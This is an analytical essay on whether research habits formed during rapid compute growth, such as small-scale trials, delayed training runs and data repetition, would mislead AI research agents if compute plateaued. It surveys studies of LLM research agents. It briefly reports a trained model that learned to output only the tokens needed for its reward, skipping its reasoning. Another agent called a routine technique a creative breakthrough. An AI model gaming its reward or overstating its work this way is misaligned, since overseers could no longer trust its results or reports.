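*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case in which a ranking from a small model partly held on a larger one. The researchers used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to search for good selections of fine-tuning data, then tested seven of them on a model with 7 billion. The top two swapped places, but they were only 0.02 points apart on the larger model, so choosing the wrong one would have made almost no difference. The third-place selection fell to fifth. It scored 2.8 points above another selection on the small model but 2.5 points below it on the larger one. A developer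 could reasonably have used the small model to find a few good candidates, but not to choose between them.

Some changes in dataset rankings come from the training settings and have little to do with model size. One learning rate can suit some datasets better than others, and tuning the small model separately for each dataset takes many runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends training the small models at a very low learning rate instead. When both the small and large models used very low rates, their rankings of the datasets agreed almost perfectly. At such rates, though, the ranking mostly reflects how closely each dataset resembles the test data, so it could favor familiar material over data that teaches the model more.

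*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments often differ from the real case in several ways at once. Researchers may replace a 90-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one, substitute fine-tuning for pretraining, and measure loss instead of task performance. They can only check whether their results hold at a larger scale by running larger experiments.

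A plateau would not remove this problem, because the final run would still be much larger than the trials, but it would make checking the trials against final runs more useful. While models are growing, a developer can confirm that small trials correctly predicted this year's results, but next year's model may be four times as large. If the target stays the same size, every completed run tests those predictions at the size of the next model. After several runs, the developer would have a record of which kinds of small experiment had predicted the results.

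If experiment compute stayed flat while AI agents produced ten times as many ideas, a trial that used to get 1% as much compute as the final run would get 0.1%. Its result would then have to hold across a thousandfold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one. More of the apparent winners would also be flukes, because the best of a thousand noisy results is more likely to be the best by luck than the best of a hundred. An automated researcher would probably do better to discard most ideas untested and give the rest larger trials.

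## Rules for spending compute

Choosing between many small trials and a few large ones is part of the wider problem of how to divide limited compute. Researchers formed these habits, too, during years of fast growth in compute. They postpone computations that would take too long on today's machines, train on fresh text in fixed proportion to a model's size, and settle disagreements by running more experiments.

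### Waiting for faster computers

When computers are improving quickly, a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later on a better machine. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues showed astronomers when to wait in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months should start at once, and a longer one should wait for a better computer. A 41-month calculation, for example, finishes about three months sooner if it starts a year later. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument for scientific simulations, and adds that Moore's law only extends a past trend and will eventually break down.

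The same reasoning applies to a training run that would take W years on today's compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the developer waits t years before starting, the total time is

T(t) = t + W / g^t

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. It pays only if W ln g is greater than 1. In that case, the best delay is

t* = ln(W ln g) / ln g

and the run itself then takes 1 / ln g years. The table applies this to a run that would take four years on today's compute.

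| Annual growth in compute (g) | Best delay (years) | Length of run (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For a project that would take four years if started now, the best delay is about 1.2 years at either fourfold or 1.5-fold annual growth, but the time saved falls from two years at the faster rate to four months at the slower one. Below about 28% annual growth, waiting saves no time. A developer that waited 1.2 years out of habit during a plateau would finish after 5.2 years instead of four.

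The formula assumes a run cannot use compute that arrives after it starts. If the developer can keep adding chips, waiting is a mistake even when growth is fast. At fourfold growth, the four-year run would finish in about 1.4 years if it started immediately and used all the new compute as it arrived.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) studied the same trade-off with a fixed deadline. The developer chooses when to buy hardware and start training to get the most computation per dollar by that date. The best run again lasts 1 / ln g years. A longer run would lose to a rival that started later with better hardware.

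The analysis finds that the longest sensible training run depends on what is improving. If only hardware gets cheaper, the limit is 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten the limit to 1.2 years, because a run usually keeps the methods it started with. Rising budgets shorten it further, to 6.5 months, or to 10.2 months if the developer can add new hardware during the run. The analysis mostly ignores rented hardware, even though renting gives developers a reason to wait and then train briefly on many more chips.

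Epoch AI has since updated the estimate for the case where hardware and algorithms improve but budgets don't grow. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold a year, which limits training runs to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit could slow that growth.

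On these figures, flat compute alone would not make very long runs sensible. If hardware stopped improving but algorithms still improved threefold a year, the limit would rise only to 10.9 months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since it depends partly on experiment compute. If it slowed to 1.6-fold a year, Gundlach's estimate for a fixed model size and fixed data, the limit would be 2.1 years. A developer could then put about three times as much compute into one run without buying any chips, but it could do this only once, and the chips would be unavailable for other work.

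Developers may not choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on LessWrong, tested the theory and found evidence against it. One response defends the limit as an upper bound, but suggests that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. They would still face those losses on a plateau, so runs might lengthen less than the formula implies. Hardware failures also make long runs difficult.

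A plateau strengthens the case for starting efficiency work early. Suppose engineers can halve the compute that the four-year run needs. If compute grows fourfold a year, this brings the finish forward by six months, and the engineers can do the work while the developer waits for more compute. On a plateau, it shortens the run by two years, so the developer should be willing to delay the run for the engineering if the work takes less than two years and the chips have other useful work in the meantime.

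### One pass over fresh data

The standard recipe for pretraining uses each piece of text about once, a weight decay of 0.1, and about 20 tokens for each parameter. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula from the Chinchilla study behind the ratio:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D are. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little text. With fixed compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so the best compromise minimizes the sum of these two terms.

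The formula assumes that every token is new to the model. Many developers simply copied their weight decay of 0.1 from GPT-3. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training data. A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to memorize it, so light regularization is usually enough.

If compute keeps growing, a recipe that fixes the ratio of tokens to parameters will eventually run out of fresh text, because quadrupling the compute doubles both the tokens and the parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. At those rates, the recipe would need twice as much text each year.

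To simulate that future, the Stanford researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens and let compute grow without limit. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, memorizing the training text and doing worse on new text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned the main settings together at each size.

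| Parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the text | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With these settings, larger models were consistently better. The largest two needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. Ensembles, in which several separately trained models average their predictions, did better still. Kim and colleagues extrapolated several fitted curves to estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best method. The factor was 3.75 for the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

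The study is about scarce text and ample compute, and its methods save text by using more compute, so they are not advice for a compute plateau. The 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP over its eight passes and did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. The same compute could have trained a 330-million-parameter model on 6.7 billion fresh tokens, 33 times the study's text limit. A developer that had the text but could not get more compute should train the smaller model on the fresh tokens.

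Text is less scarce relative to compute under a plateau than it would be if compute kept growing. If compute stays flat and the ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't change, each new run needs only as much text as the last one. Developers can reuse the same text if they train each new model from scratch. A plateau is therefore not in itself a reason to adopt ensembles, many passes over the same text, or very strong weight decay.

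Results from Lovelace and colleagues support this. They model the harm from repetition as an extra loss of P · R · N/U, where R is the number of additional passes, U is the number of unique tokens, and P measures how badly a training method overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. But when models saw each token only once, the higher weight decay gave a worse loss at every compute budget tested. The table shows results for repeated text in perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

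| Unique tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The two middle rows have the same compute. With 250 million tokens, strong weight decay was much better. With 500 million it was slightly worse, though it still had the lower average error on a set of practical tasks. The models had at most a few billion parameters, so the exact crossover points may not apply to frontier runs.

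A small shortage of text does not require a new recipe either. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one at roughly

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeats. This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. With a fixed supply of text, Chai and Xiong recommend using more compute for both larger models and more passes, up to about this point, while Lovelace and colleagues eventually recommend larger models and fewer passes. The disagreement matters less on a plateau, where there is no additional compute to allocate.

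Text could still be scarce on a plateau for other reasons. Lovelace and colleagues note that mathematics, code and less widely used languages often have far less text than developers have compute to train on. A plateau would stop these shortages from getting worse but would not end them. A company could also create a shortage by training smaller models on more text, since smaller models cost less to run. Kim and colleagues point out that developers sometimes use 2,000 tokens per parameter for this reason. With 10^24 FLOP, moving from the 20-to-1 recipe to 2,000-to-1 shrinks the model from 91 billion parameters to 9 billion and raises the text needed from 1.8 trillion tokens to 18 trillion.

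*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a rule that gives the Chinchilla split when data is free and moves toward smaller datasets and more passes as data gets more expensive. Expensive data could therefore justify repeating some data even if compute were flat.

Some methods that reduce the amount of text needed for training don't need more compute. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on four billion tokens of mathematical text, reducing the batch size raised its average test score from 30.6 to 34.5. This change requires no extra passes over the text, although small batches can use hardware less efficiently. An automated researcher with limited compute could adopt such a method if it also saved compute in tests with plenty of fresh text.

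### Settling questions with more experiments

Final training runs use only a small part of AI companies' research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
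| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from assumed chip prices and efficiency. The shares also measure spending instead of FLOP. Experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

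The open Olmo 3 project shows a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that developing the models released 2,757 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tons for the final runs.

This split gives a developer some room to adjust to a plateau. If final runs take 10% of research compute, the developer could double them by cutting everything else by 11%, or quadruple them by cutting everything else by a third. Quadrupling would replace about a year of recent growth, but the developer could do this only once and would have fewer experiments to guide the larger run.

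Growth also makes it easy to answer questions by experiment. A trial that takes 4% of this year's compute budget takes only 1% of next year's if the budget quadruples, so researchers can postpone a large trial until it takes a smaller share. On a plateau, the trial still takes 4% next year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has been rising and reached a record in August 2026. But the company also had more compute available, so the record does not show what agents could achieve with a fixed amount.

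In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether research labor can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they could examine how much the companies shifted toward compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises compute per worker by σ%. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra compute.

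In the first version of their model, research output depends on labor and total research compute. This version gave σ = 2.58, which means labor and compute are strong substitutes. The second version replaces total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, a number that falls as final runs get larger. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

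These results have very different implications for AI workers. The table shows how much research output would rise if labor increased while experiments stayed fixed. It weights both inputs equally for illustration.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

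The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu find the same contrast in most of their checks, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the first version gives 0.89, just below the dividing line. They also had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's other research spending that year at about nine times the cost of its final runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate.

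The second version is plausible if important ideas need testing near full size. Experiment compute then has to grow as fast as compute for final runs to keep the number of tests constant. If both stopped growing, the number would stop falling. If only experiment compute stopped growing, the number would keep falling, and extra AI workers could do little about it unless they learned to predict large runs from smaller experiments.

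Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labor and experiment compute to research teams. Companies could do this more cheaply by using AI agents as the labor. They could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Labor can replace compute largely because more careful researchers choose and design better experiments. Suppose a laboratory has compute for 100 trials and 5% of proposed ideas are good. If its researchers propose 100 ideas, it will find about five good ones. If AI agents propose 1,000 and the laboratory tests 100 at random, it will still find about five. But if the agents discard enough bad ideas that 10% of those tested are good, it will find about ten, as many as it would find by doubling its compute and testing 200 at random.

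The agents also need compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents used 20% of a fixed budget, the laboratory in the example could run only 80 trials, and at least 6.25% of the ideas it tested would have to be good for it to find five good ones. The agents might choose ideas well enough to achieve this, since AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments. But a laboratory that judged them by the number of trials they ran would not know whether they had.

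Many agents working in parallel may also repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent, λ, on total research effort. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%. Copies of the same model might be especially likely to propose the same ideas. Agents could avoid some duplication by searching a shared record of failed trials before requesting compute. They should also say in advance which result would change the developer's plans, because a trial that cannot change them wastes compute.

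## How an AI researcher could acquire these rules

An AI agent that discards most ideas before testing them needs research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems and methods are worth pursuing. Human researchers developed their taste while compute was growing, and AI systems learn largely from what those researchers wrote.

An AI system could pick up rules that depend on compute growth from its pretraining text, from further training that rewards it for predicting past results or matching published work, from the papers it looks up as it works, or from the workflow its operators build around it. There is some evidence on all four routes, but none of the studies measures the bias toward these rules. That would require offering an AI system the same choice of methods under different assumptions about future compute. Direct evidence appears to be scarce, so the case that AI systems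 have acquired these rules rests on inference.

### Training text

Pretraining data includes decades of papers in which researchers report which methods won. They have less reason to report how much compute had grown since the losing method was developed, or whether the winner would have won without that growth.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons for language researchers from the history of their field, says that earlier attempts to improve machine translation by modeling syntax and meaning explicitly were "obviated by the Bitter Lesson" and by neural machine translation. The remark is typical in that it leaves out the growth in compute on which Sutton's argument depends. A reader who knows Sutton's essay can fill in that premise, but a model trained on many such remarks might learn only that scalable methods win.

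To see how much the missing information could matter, suppose the literature contains 1,000 comparisons between a scalable method and a more specialized one.

| Change in compute between the two methods | Comparisons | Wins for the scalable method |
|---|---|---|
| Grew at least tenfold | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| Stayed about the same | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All comparisons | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

If the papers don't mention compute, a model can learn only the overall rate, so it will give the scalable method a 72% chance of winning any new comparison. On a plateau, the right figure would be 40%. The model could avoid this error if the papers reported the change in compute and the model learned to account for it.

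*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) used language models to score 20 years of titles and abstracts from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, against the principles in Sutton's essay. It reports significant trends in the adoption of general-purpose learning methods and in the use of more compute. This is evidence of what one field's literature rewarded up to 2024, but it does not show what models learn from that text.

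The evidence suggests that models reproduce researchers' preferences only in part. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that each paper had built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the human and AI ideas by motivation and method. The last two rows of the table come from a closer look at two of the nine models.

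| Type of idea | Human papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Main step is to integrate things | 2.4% | 34.2% |
| Main step is to replace something | 9.1% | 0.9% |

This is evidence against the simplest account of inheritance. A model that had learned to prefer simple, general methods should often propose replacing a complicated component with a simpler one. These models rarely proposed replacements. They mostly proposed combinations, which tend to have more parts than the original methods. Sutton warns against this kind of complication.

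The task may have encouraged combinations, since it involved finding gaps across several papers. But Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, and it became stronger when they let models reason for longer. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. The categories also don't measure compute, so a model that proposes elaborate combinations when asked for an idea might still recommend the more scalable method when asked to choose between two.

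Different models also tended to generate similar ideas. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. If models also share mistaken assumptions about compute, a laboratory could not correct them by taking a vote among several models.

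### Training to predict past results

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge research. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did this with results from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks. They used a language model to describe each method without its name, date or score, then formed 11,488 pairs of methods that researchers had tested on the same benchmark. They trained a model to predict which method in each pair had scored higher, given the research goal and the two descriptions.

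A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the winner whichever description came first, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% before the training and 77.1% after it. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

Mule and colleagues checked whether their models had learned to favor newer ideas. The newer idea had won in 57% of the training pairs and the older one in 18%. In the remaining pairs, both ideas came from the same year. The table shows accuracy for five versions of Qwen3-8B. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two methods of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a reward for correct ones.

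| Training method | Accuracy when the newer idea won | Accuracy when the older idea won |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| Explanations from papers, then DAPO | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| DAPO only | 77.6% | 73.0% |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| Explanations by GPT-5, then DAPO | 71.6% | 78.9% |

The most accurate version was clearly better at recognizing the winner when it was the newer idea, but it had learned more than a preference for novelty. It was right for about 81% of the test pairs from different years, while always choosing the newer idea would have been right for 72%. The size of the bias depended on the training method, and one version had the opposite bias. The version trained with Dr. GRPO sometimes justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

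Mule and colleagues argue that recent ideas are often stronger, which would make some preference for them reasonable. But newer methods can score higher because of better ideas or more compute, and leaderboard scores do not separate the two. Each pair came from a single period, which probably limited the difference in compute, although a period could cover several years when a leaderboard had few entries. The study therefore shows that some models are biased toward newer ideas, but it is an inference that part of this bias reflects growing compute. If it does, the models would overrate new methods on a plateau, when newer methods would win only if their ideas were better.

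There is also some evidence that this kind of judgment does not transfer well. Mule and colleagues tested the models on 705 pairs from outside language processing, all from 2024 or later. The version that scored 77.1% on language tasks scored 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5. Part of the drop is probably due to a harder test, because the new pairs included methods with very similar scores. Even so, a plateau would also change conditions, and the past results used for training would not show its effects.

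Reinforcement learning would not necessarily teach a model why the winners won. In this study the reward depended only on the answer and its format, and one version learned to skip its reasoning and output only the nine tokens needed for the reward. A model that learned "the bigger model wins" would receive the same reward as one that learned "the bigger model wins if the compute is available," but only the second would change its prediction when the compute was unavailable.

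### Training to match published work

Some researchers train models to propose research that resembles what people later publish. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) built 2,823 training examples from machine-learning conference papers published in 2024 and tested the trained models against papers from 2025. Another model scored each proposal from 1 to 10 by how closely it matched the later papers.

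A score like this rewards a model for predicting what researchers will choose to do, and in both years they made those choices while compute was growing. A proposal that would be valuable only on a compute plateau could score badly because researchers had no reason to pursue it. Training of this kind gives a model an incentive to favor proposals that suit growing compute, but no study has shown that it changes how a model weighs future compute.

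Current agents are far from matching human choices. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and asked them for proposals. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared the works cited and ideas in these proposals with those in papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.

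On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They came closer to the human papers in their motivations than in their approaches. In machine learning systems, for example, the best set of proposals from Llama 4 Scout matched the motivations of 23.5% of the human papers but the approaches of only 1.3%. The human papers matched one another at rates of 42.6% and 4.0%. More information about the field barely helped, and increasing the number of proposals up to 17-fold didn't close the gap.

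Blind reviews suggest that the agents scored low because their ideas were weak, rather than because they had independent judgment that might be useful on a plateau. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the expected success of the proposals at 50 and that of the papers at 71. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, at 47, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked. But the reviewers were also working in 2026, and might not have recognized an idea that would pay off only if compute stopped growing.

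*IdeaTaste* is weak evidence about the best automated researchers, since its six models do not include the strongest now available. It also gives no reason to assume that newer models will imitate researchers more closely by default. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four released in 2026 averaged 14%, even though the newer models' training data could have included some of the 2026 papers. If developers trained models to raise this score, the models might adopt more of researchers' assumptions, including those about compute.

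### Ten weeks with one agent

An agent could also acquire the rules while it works, from the papers it finds or the procedure it follows. The most detailed evidence is a University College Dublin case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), in which a single agent worked on a computer vision problem for about ten weeks.

The attention layers in an ordinary vision transformer relate parts of an image to one another. The agent had to design a network whose attention layers related only channels, which are the features a network computes across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because standard recipes would not apply, so some of the agent's intuitions were likely to be wrong.

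The agent proposed one change at a time, wrote down its reasons, edited the code and submitted a training run. It kept the change if the result beat the current best design and undid it otherwise. It tested roughly 100 hypotheses and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on a single processor. The median run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

The work began on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, with a model that grew to about 6 million parameters. The agent raised accuracy from 69.7% to 96.6%. Its first successful change, which added a standard layer after each attention layer, produced four-fifths of that gain. Later progress was much slower. Only six of 29 hypotheses in one stretch succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. The agent got past this slow stretch after the researchers gave it access to the literature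 and explicitly allowed it to change the model's code.

The researchers then moved the agent to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and enlarged the model to 22 million parameters. Three settings the agent had chosen on CIFAR-10 now had the opposite effect.

| Setting | Effect on accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect on accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
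| Label smoothing (trains toward less certain answers) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skips random layers during training) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

The agent carried over its old choices without flagging that conditions had changed. It re-checked them only because a human told it to re-tune at the new scale, and it then needed several more hypotheses to recover. This is the closest example in the evidence to the failure that would matter on a plateau, where an agent keeps applying a rule after the conditions behind it have changed. But the agent carried over its own results from a few weeks earlier, not an assumption about compute growth.

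The experiment also can't show that the larger model caused the reversals, because the dataset changed at the same time. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. All three settings help prevent a model from memorizing its training data, so the change of dataset alone might explain the reversals. The evaluation procedure also changed somewhat. The experiment was a single run of one agent on one problem, and no human researcher attempted the same task for comparison.

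The agent correctly overturned one standard choice. Transformers usually divide attention among several parallel "heads". The agent tried this twice and kept a single head because accuracy fell both times, first by 1.13 points and then by 0.36. It reasoned that dividing the spatial information among several heads left each one less able to compare channels. The agent's training text must have contained the standard advice many times, yet it followed its own results. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether discoveries like this show real insight or repeat patterns from the training data.

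In the last phase, the agent worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. It tested 18 hypotheses and kept two. After its best result, it tried five variations on the same idea, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of design, but then proposed another variation. An agent might similarly acknowledge that compute had stopped growing and still choose methods as if it were growing, so asking what it believes about compute would not be enough to detect the bias.

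### Familiar papers and techniques

Once the agent in Dublin could search the literature, it kept returning to a small set of familiar, well-cited papers and rarely used newer or less-cited ones. Safdar and Saadeldin think this preference came from the model, since nobody had told it to favor familiar sources.

This habit could favor methods that suit growing compute. Researchers keep citing methods that still work as models get larger and soon forget tricks that help only at one size, even if a developer is now stuck at that size. An agent that reads mostly well-cited papers would rarely come across such tricks. This is an inference about citations, and the case study did not compare how well the methods in the agent's sources would scale.

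Agents can read widely without becoming correspondingly original. When *IdeaTaste* assigned each agent a topic, four of the six models cited papers up to three times as diverse as those human researchers cited, but their proposals still repeated one another more than human papers did. This suggests that better retrieval alone would not remove an assumption learned in training.

Agents also rely on familiar techniques, and sometimes mistake them for new ones. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each run used eight Nvidia H200 processors for 12 hours. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and the average improvement ranged from 4.4% for Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents achieved this mostly with routine engineering. Claude repeatedly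 described a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, although this method of lowering the learning rate along a smooth curve has been standard practice for years.

An agent that can't tell standard techniques from new ones may not know where its preferences came from, so it could present an old rule about scaling as its own conclusion from the evidence. Claude's and Gemini's usual moves included using larger models, and Claude often trained for longer. These choices resemble a preference for scale, but they are not evidence that the agents were counting on more compute later, because a larger model can be the right choice at today's compute. The agents had a fixed amount of hardware, and the published models may have been too small for it.

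The same agents made small adjustments that researchers expecting compute to grow might consider a waste of time. Claude tuned hyperparameters in 56% of the tasks and Codex in 44%. After finding a useful change early in a run, agents often spent the remaining hours adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it. This looks more like overvaluing small gains than discounting them.

### The workflow around the model

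An agent's procedure can favor one kind of method regardless of what the model has learned. Safdar and Saadeldin argue that most of their agent's caution came from a rule to keep a change if it improved accuracy and undo it otherwise. Under this rule, the agent could not keep a promising but weaker design for later or combine two changes that had failed separately.

A rule like this would lead the agent to discard any method that starts out worse than the standard recipe, even one that would overtake it at a larger scale. The agent would behave as if compute would never grow, even if it had learned from its training text that scalable methods win.

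Other workflows could have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer's software tests every change at three model sizes and rejects any change whose gain shrinks from one size to the next. This is a sensible precaution while models are growing. On a plateau, the same software would reject changes that still help at the size the developer uses. The assumption that models will keep growing would be part of the acceptance rule, so replacing the AI researcher with a better model would not remove it.

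No study has compared these two workflows, but there is evidence that an agent's workflow strongly affects what it does. After the Dublin researchers gave their agent access to the literature, the share of its hypotheses that changed the model's code rose from 5% to 76%. They changed the instructions at the same time, so access to papers may not have been the main cause.

Zhong, Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison that kept the models, hardware and time limit the same. They added written guidance on finding ideas and managing experiments, and an hourly reminder to check whether the work was still creative. Claude's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%.

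Part of this guidance told the agent to act as a "crazy research scientist" who disdains hyperparameter tuning and is satisfied only by groundbreaking ideas. This put something close to the discount on clever tricks directly into the agent's instructions. The persona was part of a package that improved results with fixed compute, so disdain for tuning is not always a mistake when compute is flat. But the package also told agents to make better use of their processors, and the study does not show how much the persona contributed. In a longer plateau, after agents had found the larger improvements, the same instruction could lead them to neglect worthwhile small gains.

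### Reasons to expect the opposite

The research literature does not consistently assume that compute will grow. Sutton states this premise at the start of his essay, so a model trained on the essay has seen the premise as well as the conclusion. If he is right that most researchers had treated computation as constant, many of the papers in a model's training data were written under that assumption, which would be correct on a plateau.

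Those data also include much work on efficiency, from methods for small models to contests with fixed hardware, and some of it shows up in the ideas models propose. When Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two models, they found that quantization, which saves memory and computation by storing numbers less precisely, was one of the concepts more common in AI ideas than in human ones. The models accounted for about 87% of its appearances, compared with the two-thirds expected if models and humans had used it equally.

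Agents can also do useful research when their instructions set a firm limit on compute. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents improve three public training recipes. In one task, the agents had to train a language model of at most 16 megabytes in ten minutes on eight processors. Another task fixed the time for pretraining a small language model, and in the third, the agents looked for the fastest way to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy.

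The agents ran 1,197 trials, and no human chose or repaired any of them. They improved on all three recipes:

- The ten-minute model's loss fell by 0.81%.
- The small language model's score on a set of standard tests rose by 38.7%.
- The image classifier's training time fell by 4.6%.

In the second task, one agent found that the attention code was slow and fixed it. Later agents used the time this saved to train on more text. The agents adapted to a fixed budget by combining known techniques, but they didn't invent a new kind of model.

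This is good evidence that agents can work within a limit when the test enforces it. It is weaker evidence about choices that depend on compute over several years, because Ning and colleagues' agents never had to weigh an immediate gain against a later one. A capable model given the expected growth rate could make that comparison with the crossover formula, which is simple arithmetic. The greater danger may be that nobody states the growth rate, so the model has to assume one based on its training.

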